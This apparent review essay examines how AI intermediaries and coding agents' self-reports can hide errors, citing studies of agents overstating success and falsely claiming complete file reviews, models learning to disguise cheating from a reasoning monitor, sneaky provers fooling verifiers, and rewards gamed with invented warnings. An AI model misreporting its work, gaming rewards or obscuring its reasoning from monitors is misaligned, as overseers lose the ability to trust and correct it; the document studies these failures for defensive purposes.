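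A direct test would randomly vary whether analysts see alerts with charts, prose or both, then compare their decisions with later evidence, such as police orders. It would need many false alerts, because those are the ones where analysts should disagree with the system.

### Asking the model to argue against the prediction

Suh and colleagues propose that the language model act as a devil's advocate, looking for reasons to doubt the prediction rather than translating SHAP values into an agreeable story. Their suggested prompts tell it to state uncertainty, offer competing explanations, look for bias, and describe small changes that would reverse the result. At the bank, such a model might list the features that lowered a customer's risk score and suggest innocent reasons for a sudden deposit.

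*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* is a position paper and doesn't test these prompts. Some of them also need information that SHAP values don't contain. In one sample response, the program is 78% confident but its "decision boundary is unstable", meaning that a small change in the input could flip the answer. Someone has to try such changes to find this out. Otherwise, the language model's output may include a technical-sounding doubt with no basis, which is no better than baseless reassurance.

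An objection, like a hedge, is useful only if it is stronger or more common when the prediction is wrong. A model that can argue for any prediction can also argue against it, so its objections may be just as strong and common when the prediction is right.

The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment are the closest test of the idea. People who saw only supporting arguments accepted 66.0% of answers, while those who saw arguments for and against accepted 57.3%, the same share as people who saw no explanation. The opposing arguments had a less clear effect on people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, was only slightly higher than with one-sided explanations, and chance could easily explain the difference.

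Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar with highlights. Their adaptive version showed evidence for the second most likely answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended. But doubting an answer helps only if the person can then find a better one, and participants' overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

Another approach is to choose the explanation based on how much the reader trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing artificial cases. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

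Srinivasan and Thomason showed people arguments for an AI's advice when their trust in it was low and arguments against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. These gains are more encouraging than the results of showing everyone the same two-sided text, but each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. Short forced pauses also reduced overreliance but didn't stop people from rejecting good advice.

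Objections and pauses have drawbacks that may limit their use. Suh and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think harder reduced overreliance, but users rated them lowest. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that these designs also made people rely less on correct advice. Showing objections only to people who trust the AI too much would spare everyone else the extra work, but Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask participants to rate their trust after every decision. Their estimates of trust from behaviour alone weren't accurate enough to use.

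## When agents report on their own work

An AI agent usually ends a long task with a short report of what it did. The report is a rewrite of the agent's log, and the person who asked for the work may read nothing else. Here the same model is both the upstream system and the intermediary.

An agent reporting on its own work has one advantage because it normally has the record of which files it opened and which tests failed. The writer agent in the Boeing example, by contrast, never saw the company's filings.

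Training may have favoured reports of success. If a grader reads only the final message, an agent can score as well by claiming that a test passed as by making it pass, and the claim takes less work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a model trained to simulate an agent's surroundings, which learned to insert assurances of success into its output. A judge model then gave it higher scores, although its accuracy hadn't improved. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Neither study tested whether such rewards caused the false reports it found.

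### Unfaithful claims in real reports

Yang and colleagues studied conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. They counted a claim about the agent's work as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or didn't support it, so some unfaithful claims may be true. One researcher compared 435 reports, each from a different session, with the logs that preceded them, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

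Some claims couldn't be settled from the logs and others may have gone unexamined, so the true share could be higher. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so their sessions may not be typical of work inside companies.

Yang and colleagues sorted the errors into types using a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Several examples involve a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code.

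| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent sent its changes to a branch that the pull request didn't use |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line showing only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, stated as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the healthy service was still running the old version |

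The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They cover only errors that a user noticed. A developer soon finds out that a feature doesn't work, but has little reason to question a wrong explanation if the repair succeeds anyway. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody catches.

Many of these claims accompanied real work. Before writing "Done", the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a checker looking for invented test results would have found none. But the changes went to the wrong destination, which the tests didn't cover.

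After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading and typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of the messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though broken software would have annoyed them even if the agent had reported it honestly.

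### Checking a report against its log

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the log and return a verdict with the evidence. The four categories guide its checks. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and log and asked it only to find any unfaithful claims.

They scored both methods by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of flagged items that deserved a flag with the share of deserving items that the method flagged, and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector reached 93.06%, about 13 points above the simpler method's 80.42%. The published percentages imply these counts:

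| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 289 of 484 | 78 of 1,872 | 1.98 |
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 | 42 of 1,872 | 3.13 |

FaithDetector caught more errors than the simple request and raised fewer false alarms, so it did more than lower the threshold for flagging an error. It raised about one false alarm for every ten reports. In one case, it caught an error that the simple request missed. An agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button.

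The gain came from a more structured way of checking, much as Kaliutau's checklist helped models compare two passages. Both methods had the log, so the test doesn't show how much worse a checker would do with only the report. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors, and that finding what the detector misses would require searching beyond the claims already extracted.

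A report can also match its log and still give a false impression of the work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and let them practise on a few sample cases. The builders' own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on agents tuned towards a measurable target. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

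Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on new ones. If a builder reports the sample score, its report matches its log, and a detector like Yang and colleagues' would have no reason to flag it. Finding the problem takes new tests, because the log contains no evidence of it.

### Reviews that skip files

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents had reviewed all the files they were supposed to, a claim that is easier to verify. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each job fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The instructions also asked agents to report how they had scoped the review.

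Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if a single line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its helpers, even through a search. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where every file counted as read, the agents had covered less than half of the lines.

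An agent that skips files can say so, leave the gap unmentioned or falsely claim a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading, and a judge model sorted the reports. The table covers only runs with unread files and shows six of the twelve models:

| Model | Admitted the gap | Left it undisclosed | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
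| Claude Fable 5 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| All twelve models | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues counted both false statements and undisclosed gaps, and Claude Opus 5 ranked as the most honest model, although more than half of its incomplete reviews were still misleading. If they had counted only false statements, Grok-4.6 would have ranked first and Opus 5 eighth.

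The two kinds of misleading report need different checks. A false claim of a complete review contradicts the log, so a program that checks claims one by one can catch it. An undisclosed gap, such as the failed runs missing from the sentence about 412 ms, leaves no claim to check. To find a gap in a review, a checker has to list the files the task required the agent to read and look for each one in the log.

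### Whether the gaps hid real problems

Each job also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The share they missed varied with what they had read and what they disclosed:

| Run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
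| Left a gap undisclosed | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted a gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

When agents falsely claimed completeness, they missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate they did when they opened every file. They missed even more when they admitted a gap, so an admission was a useful sign of error. However, only 367 of the 1,702 missed defects came with an admission. Treating an admission as a flag for a missed defect therefore gives a hit rate of 21.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.5% and a d′ of about 0.7.

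These figures combine five jobs of unequal difficulty. Agents admitted gaps more often when reviewing mathematical proofs than in the other jobs, and the defects in proofs were harder to find. This could explain part of the high miss rate among reports that admitted gaps. The 1.8 ratio may also partly reflect differences between jobs.

Handing work to helper agents increased coverage without making the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited helpers. When helpers were required, the models opened every file more often, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, this share was higher than without helpers, possibly because the main agent relies on its helpers' reports, which adds another handoff where an omission can pass unnoticed. Smyth and colleagues quote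 Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The rates come from demanding reviews, and agents may report ordinary work more accurately. Smyth and colleagues used large file collections with defects spread across several files, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results less favourable to that model.

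### Extracts linked to steps in the log

Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose showing reviewers short extracts from an agent's log alongside its code changes, with each item linked to the step it came from. An ordinary program would scan the log for events such as edits, searches, abandoned attempts and test runs. For testing, the extract would list:

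- the checks that the agent ran after its last edit, and their results
- whether each check belonged to the project or was a script the agent wrote
- whether the agent changed a check between runs

The extract would also include the agent's reasons for its edits, but label them as the agent's explanation. A reviewer could then distinguish the agent's claim that the tests passed from a recorded test result.

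In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a software plugin "should start normally" after a 19-millisecond test. The test had used a mock client, a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the test and its conditions, then saying that a normal start has not been checked. This way, readers know what the agent has done and what to test next.

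A link to the log doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the claim. Estes and colleagues would have a program confirm that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text, but this check might not verify conclusions drawn from that text. The agent that wrote "All clean" could have cited a genuine line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", which the tool can print even when it has found errors. Yang and colleagues think showing the line beside the claim would have exposed the problem, but a reader would need to know how the tool behaves.

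Giving a checker more of the agent's log doesn't always help. Estes and colleagues cite a study by Guo and colleagues in which the full log didn't give the best balance between catching faulty code changes and accepting sound ones. They also cite evidence that the agent's written reasoning can mislead programs that use the log to choose between changes.

Estes and colleagues have not yet tested their extracts with reviewers. They plan to show people the code changes alone, the raw log or the extracts, and mainly to measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. They will also need to count how often reviewers reject correct changes.

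*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which judge models review complete agent runs and add numbered links to the places in the log where problems occurred. Explyt, a coding-assistant company, runs it every night to catch faults in its own agent. One summary of these reviews included cases where the agent's final report claimed that tests had passed, although the log showed failed checks. From small, informal trials, Podivilov and colleagues had the impression that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they leave a formal study to future work.

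A model writes these reviews, so they can leave out problems just as an agent's report can. A developer can follow the links to check what a review includes, but can't use them to find a failure that the judge overlooked. Estes and colleagues' program could use a fixed rule to list every failed check, which would make such omissions less likely.

### Summaries in place of a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may show users a summary instead. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that a different model writes the summary and that the reasoning model doesn't receive it. The reasoning model therefore can't correct a misleading summary, and the user can't compare the summary with the original because Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. On Anthropic's newer models, the default setting returns no reasoning text,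 so developers have to request the summary.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar page from the time of GPT-5.5, also says the company doesn't expose the raw text and provides summaries only on request. It mentions "summarizers" whose settings vary by model, but doesn't specify whether a separate model writes the summaries.

Anthropic says that summarising a model's reasoning prevents misuse, and OpenAI notes that a model may generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one answer, more than most users would read. Anthropic also says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but its page cites no test of whether they preserve signs of error.

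A summary could easily remove those signs. Suppose a model reasons, "The total is 63. That may count March twice, but I'll keep it." A summary such as "I added up the monthly figures" would keep the main idea but leave out the doubt. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They didn't test this, because their experiments used open models whose full reasoning they could read.

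Sometimes a model returns no summary to check. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, OpenAI models returned empty summaries in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under three sets of instructions. The bills for those calls included thousands of reasoning tokens.

An experiment by Palod and colleagues with exam problems comes closest to testing what readers lose when they see a summary instead of the full reasoning. People told right answers from wrong ones slightly better with the full reasoning, but chance could easily explain the difference.

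In a larger study, *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems with an AI's answer alone, with the full reasoning before the answer, or with a summary beside it. People who saw the summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer. Performance on the problems doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes people caught. The summary and the full reasoning also appeared at different times, which complicates comparing them.

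People's preferences may be a poor guide to the best format. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared ways of presenting reasoning, some of it with planted errors. The formats people preferred could also lead them to flag correct reasoning as wrong, or to trust what they read without wanting to verify it.

Models checking a solution may miss errors even when they can read every step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics problems to check. Without the correct answer, the models averaged 63.7% accuracy, with sound and faulty solutions weighted equally. Guessing would give 50%.

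In a second test, seven of the checkers read solutions with wrong final answers. When the instructions falsely said that a solution's own answer was known to be correct, the checkers flagged a share of these solutions that was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer to compare. Trusting a statement that the result is right can therefore make a checker miss errors in reasoning that it can read in full. An agent's claim of success might have a similar effect on someone reading its log, though probably a weaker one if the reader doesn't assume the claim is true.

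Yeadon and colleagues also cite work by Algaba and colleagues on predicting whether a model's answer is correct. In that work, the benefit of a reasoning summary or the full reasoning depended on how capable the reader was and whether it could see the original question.

Measuring what a commercial model's summaries lose requires both the full reasoning and the summary, and only the developer has both. The developer could run a planted-error test on its own summariser. Outside researchers can run one on open models, but their results would apply to a commercial product only if its summariser behaved like the one they tested.

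## Training and building intermediaries that keep errors checkable

A developer who finds that an intermediary hides errors can retrain it or change what readers see alongside its text. Retraining needs a score that rises when errors become easier to catch. The rebuilt preference pairs made summaries more faithful, but they don't provide such a score. Prover-verifier games come closer to providing one. In these games, one model writes solutions and a weaker model tries to tell which are correct.

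### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained language models this way on grade-school maths problems with known answers, adapting a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The game has three roles:

- the helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts
- the sneaky prover tries to write a wrong solution that the verifier accepts
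- the verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be right

One model plays both provers, with different instructions. The aim is to satisfy two conditions, which real models only approximate. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, so there are no false alarms on that prover's work. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it, which gives it a hit rate of 100%.

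In each round of training, the verifier first learns from solutions labelled right or wrong. The provers then train by reinforcement learning against that verifier, usually until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. The next verifier also trains on those wrong solutions, so the same trick stops working. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a new trick.

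The verifier in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor settings caused both failures.

### Results with human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether text that suits a small model also suits people. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so someone who accepted every solution would have scored about 50%. The wrong solutions were mistakes the models had made themselves.

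OpenAI's summary of its own work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that solutions grew longer, solved each problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible when training rewarded only correct answers. People made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less heavily trained solutions. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in the same direction. Training for correctness alone lowered a model judge's readability scores by 2.1 points, while training with several listener models kept them high.

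By the end of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. The game therefore prevented checkability from falling but didn't improve it. The prover's own accuracy also improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

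Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge as training went on. This finding comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results.

### A translator for a fixed solver

The prover in this game solves the problem itself, whereas an intermediary restates another system's answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the work between two models, one to find the answer and another to turn its reasoning into a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness and then freeze it. A translator, which serves as the intermediary, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check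 it.

Let z be a translation by the faithful translator, which must keep the solver's answer, and z′ one by the sneaky translator, which must end with a wrong answer. The verifier gives each a score v between 0 and 1. The verifier and the translators maximise

> R<sub>V</sub> = −½ E[ℓ(v(z), correct(z)) + ℓ(v(z′), correct(z′))]
>
> R<sub>T</sub> = ½ E[r(v(z), faithful(z)) + r(v(z′), 1 − correct(z′))]

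E is the average over problems, and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the score matches the truth. The function correct is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and faithful(z) is 1 if z ends with the solver's answer. The reward r is always higher for a translation that follows its role's rule than for one that breaks it. Among translations that follow the rule, r rises with the verifier's score.

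Kim and Lee consider the case where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. They prove that the game is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy, exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct translations and rejects every wrong solution.

They tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems:

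| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver, then translator | 56.9% |
| Older prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but its instructions included that answer and told it to end with it. The 22.3% figure comes from Kim and Lee's rerun of the older method, which used small open models, an altered reward and only four rounds. They point out that the prover in this rerun could not reason before writing its proof, which could also have lowered its accuracy. They report that the original experiment had a much smaller gap, with about 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone.

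Translation therefore barely reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee ran no test with people, so it is unknown whether translation made the solutions easier to check.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about what a sound verifier can detect. It doesn't require the translator to expose errors or show any working. If a verifier could solve every problem itself, it would accept all right answers and reject all wrong ones without reading the steps, so a translator that returned only "Answer: 168" would satisfy all three conditions. In practice, the translator writes useful steps because the small verifier's abilities are limited, and those limits are not part of the theorem.

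The faithfulness reward also depends only on the final answer, even though the translator is instructed to give the solver's "exact same reasoning". If the solver made a visible error on the way to a wrong answer, the translator can write a new derivation that omits the error, reaches the same wrong answer, and still counts as perfectly faithful. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a small version of this problem, in which a model must produce 12 digits but the reward depends only on the last two, so cheats get the same reward as correct answers. Even a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers often follow invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems.

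In one of Kim and Lee's published samples, the faithful translator leaves out a step that supports a correct answer. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver wrote 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator kept the first calculation but omitted the addition and ended with "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps but ended with "Answer: 126 books". A hurried reader could easily prefer the sneaky version because its answer matches the last number calculated.

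### The reward when the solver is wrong

In theory, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing translation even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are trying to trick the verifier in that case. In training, they used a different reward designed to discourage this.

For each solution, the translator writes four versions. The program converts the verifier's scores for the four to a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version that changes the solver's answer gets −2, and so does one whose score is average or below. A version with an above-average score u earns +u if the solver was right and −u if it was wrong. Suppose all four versions keep the solver's answer:

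| Verifier's raw score | Rescaled score | Reward if solver right | Reward if solver wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.39 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −0.28 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | +0.28 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| 2 | +1.39 | +1.39 | −1.39 |

When the solver is wrong, the version just above average in persuasiveness gets the highest reward, and even the most persuasive version gets a higher reward than the two least persuasive. If the first version scored low because it included the comment "this step doesn't follow", it would receive the same −2 reward as a version with a changed answer.

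The same holds for other numbers. With four versions, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.73, so the penalty for being persuasive is always smaller than the penalty for being unpersuasive. If all four versions keep the solver's answer, reward and persuasiveness are positively correlated in every group where the scores differ, even when the answer is wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues used a similar reward, with a flat −1 for unconvincing solutions, because training worked better when it prioritized persuasiveness. But their helpful prover could avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by finding the right one, whereas Kim and Lee's translator isn't allowed to change the answer.

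The next verifier trains on these translations with the correct labels, so it may learn to reject them, but a human reader doesn't get that training. A simple fix would be to reverse the ranking when the solver is wrong, so that the least persuasive faithful version gets the highest reward. However, the translator would then need to be able to tell from the solver's text that the answer was wrong. Otherwise it would have no basis for writing differently, and the two rewards would conflict.

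Kim and Lee's test set would be enough to check whether translation hides errors. The solver got about 440 of the 1,024 problems wrong. People could judge those solutions, along with a sample of correct ones, in raw form, in translation, and with both shown together. The 440 errors are enough to detect a ten-percentage-point fall in the share of errors people catch, and all of them are real solver mistakes.

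### Rewards from a monitor's success

Another option is to reward a model based on what a monitor concludes from its text. Anwar and colleagues trained models on tasks with a loophole and found that the choice of reward matters a great deal. In one task, a program could pass by handling only two visible test cases. In another, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a maths problem. A monitor read the model's reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

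Rewarding the model whenever the monitor detected no cheating backfired. On the programming task, cheating declined for about 400 training steps, then returned with reasoning that looked honest. On the maths task and a third task, translating theorems into a formal language, misleading reasoning appeared even without the monitor-based reward and became worse with it.

Anwar and colleagues then added a term that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. The model writes 16 reasoning texts and outputs for each prompt, and each output earns

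> log(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of the output given each of the 16 reasoning texts)

The information term is high when a particular output follows from a particular piece of reasoning. With this term, cheating disappeared from the programming task, never became established in the maths task and became less common in the third. Another reward gave the model +1 when the monitor's verdict was right and −1 when it was wrong, which requires correct labels for every example. The information term uses no labels, and on the first two tasks it ended with nearly the same monitor accuracy.

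A judge model rated the readability of the final models' reasoning at 3.9 to 4.0 out of 4 under every reward, including those that produced disguised cheating, so readability ratings would not have revealed the cheating. Ratings of how completely the reasoning explained the output did change. On the programming task, for example, they rose from 1.7 to 2.6 when the information term was added to the monitor's reward.

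Some readability measures could favour removing evidence of possible errors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts brevity as good for readability and backtracking as an obstacle to understanding. A line such as "that may count March twice" is backtracking, but it is also the reader's best reason to check the total. The paper also tests whether a weaker model can continue a partial solution. This is closer to checking, but a weaker model could also continue a fluent solution that is wrong.

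A model can also game an information term. Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated information rose by about a quarter. They consider the effect on the estimate unimportant, and a judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, but the copying shows that a model can quickly adjust its text to the measure.

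These experiments did not apply this term to rewriting, though it is easy to imagine how they could. The intermediary would get a higher reward when its text made the raw output easier to predict. Keeping "Three runs failed" would raise the reward because it helps a reader reconstruct the program's line about 412 ms, but so would keeping a serial number. The term rewards information about the whole output, and only some of that information helps show whether the output is wrong.

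### Training models to express doubt

A model can also learn to sound less sure when it is likely to be wrong. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a speaker model on trivia questions, using a listener model that accepted or rejected each answer. They told the listener to ignore its own knowledge and used a program to blank out the answer itself, so the listener had to judge by how confident the speaker sounded. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated accepting a wrong answer as a worse failure than rejecting a right one.

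Five people then judged answers from one small model before and after this training, leaving out questions whose answers they knew. Their counts allow a calculation of d′:

| Speaker | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 of 42 | 6 of 37 | 0.27 |
| After training | 24 of 41 | 7 of 37 | 1.10 |

People rejected many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Of these studies, this one comes closest to training for detectability and then measuring it in people. With so few answers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from about zero to 1.7.

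The trained model hedged more and sometimes said "I don't know". It also became more emphatic when it was right. For example, its reason for dating Pearl Harbor to December was "Duh". Emphasis helps only while the model's estimates of its own accuracy remain reliable.

A model answering trivia questions has some signal of whether its answer is right, but an intermediary needs to get a similar signal from the upstream system. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, describe a two-step method that would suit an intermediary. They first train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, which should match how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A second model then edits the text, using suggested hedges that match the scores. It has to work these into natural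 prose without changing how confident each sentence is.

Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score over ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match between stated and underlying confidence. After editing, the average was 0.82. Qwen3 8B's average rose from 0.54 to 0.83 and was still 0.83 after editing. On individual datasets, editing moved the score by at most 0.06 in either direction. These small changes are encouraging, given how often models changed the certainty of scientific findings even when told to preserve it. The two measures aren't comparable, but giving the editor a list of suitable hedges probably helps, because it doesn't have to infer the writer's confidence from the wording.

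These scores measure agreement with the model's own confidence, which may be misplaced. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the method will present that answer as certain. Human raters overwhelmingly found the edited hedges more natural and varied than those of an earlier method, but Liu and colleagues didn't ask them to find errors.

### Rewarding detectability itself

A developer might reward the intermediary for the checker's d′, since d′ measures what the developer wants. The developer would plant errors in some raw outputs, have the intermediary rewrite a batch, and compute the checker's d′ on that batch. Unlike the hit rate, d′ doesn't rise if the intermediary puts the same warning on everything.

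Selective false warnings would work better for the intermediary. Suppose a checker reading raw outputs flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, a d′ of 1.68. During training, the intermediary learns to recognise planted errors from their artificial wording. It adds "the instrument may be out of calibration" to 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, although the raw outputs don't mention calibration. A checker who relies on this warning has a d′ of 2.56, so the intermediary gets a large reward for a warning it made up.

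Natural errors lack the artificial wording. If the intermediary puts its warning on 30% of them and on 10% of correct outputs, the same checker's d′ is 0.76, less than half its value with the raw outputs. The training score has risen even though natural errors have become harder to detect. Readers may also come to take a missing warning as a sign that the output is correct.

If the checker is a model that trains alongside the intermediary, almost any difference in style can mark the wrong outputs, even one that doesn't look like a warning and wouldn't help a human reader. Kirchner and colleagues saw something like this with an alternative reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness. The helpful and sneaky provers appeared to settle into distinct styles that a tiny program could tell apart, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned the styles instead of the mathematics.

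Rewards from model judges also have more general weaknesses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists overconfidence, sensitivity to option order and a tendency to reward irrelevant features such as length. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that training against a judge cut the share of answers in the right script from 98.6% to 24.5% on tasks that called for English. The judge couldn't see the model's reasoning, and a bonus for keeping it short cut its average length from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved.

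Several precautions would make a detection-based reward harder to game. The developer can require every warning to quote the raw output and have an ordinary program confirm the quote, which would rule out the invented calibration problem. Final tests can use natural errors and checkers, including people, that had no part in training. The same Indic-language project recommends penalising a property only when it leaves a permitted range, instead of rewarding every further change. For example, an intermediary might lose reward for putting warnings on more than 5% of correct outputs but gain nothing for going below that.

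A batch's d′ also gives little information about how much each rewrite contributed to it. A simpler reward for a single text is the logarithm of the probability that the checker assigned to the correct verdict. If an output is wrong, the intermediary gets a higher reward when the checker puts the chance of error at 80% than at 60%. Averaged over many texts, this reward increases with the usable information in the rewrites. It requires a calibrated checker, and it can be gamed in the same ways.

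### Showing the raw output and the edits

Some remedies need no training, because they don't depend on the intermediary to preserve the evidence. The simplest is to show the raw output beside the rewritten text. Doing this for the line about 412 ms adds about a dozen words and restores all three reasons for doubt. Showing a 400-word medical letter beside its 250-word plain-language version raises the reading time from one minute to more than two and a half. A full side-by-side view is useless for the agent whose run would take 650 hours to read, so each claim has to link to a step in the log instead.

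A checker with the raw output may still not use it, as the test with tampered energy forecasts showed. Placing each rewritten sentence next to its source passage would at least reduce the searching. How many false alarms the raw text causes depends on the reader. An engineer knows which oddities in a log are routine, while a patient may worry about a harmless abbreviation.

When the intermediary makes small edits, a diff, which marks every deletion and insertion, is quicker to read. A pharmacist who sees "oxyconosol" struck out and "oxycontin" in its place has good reason to replay the recording.

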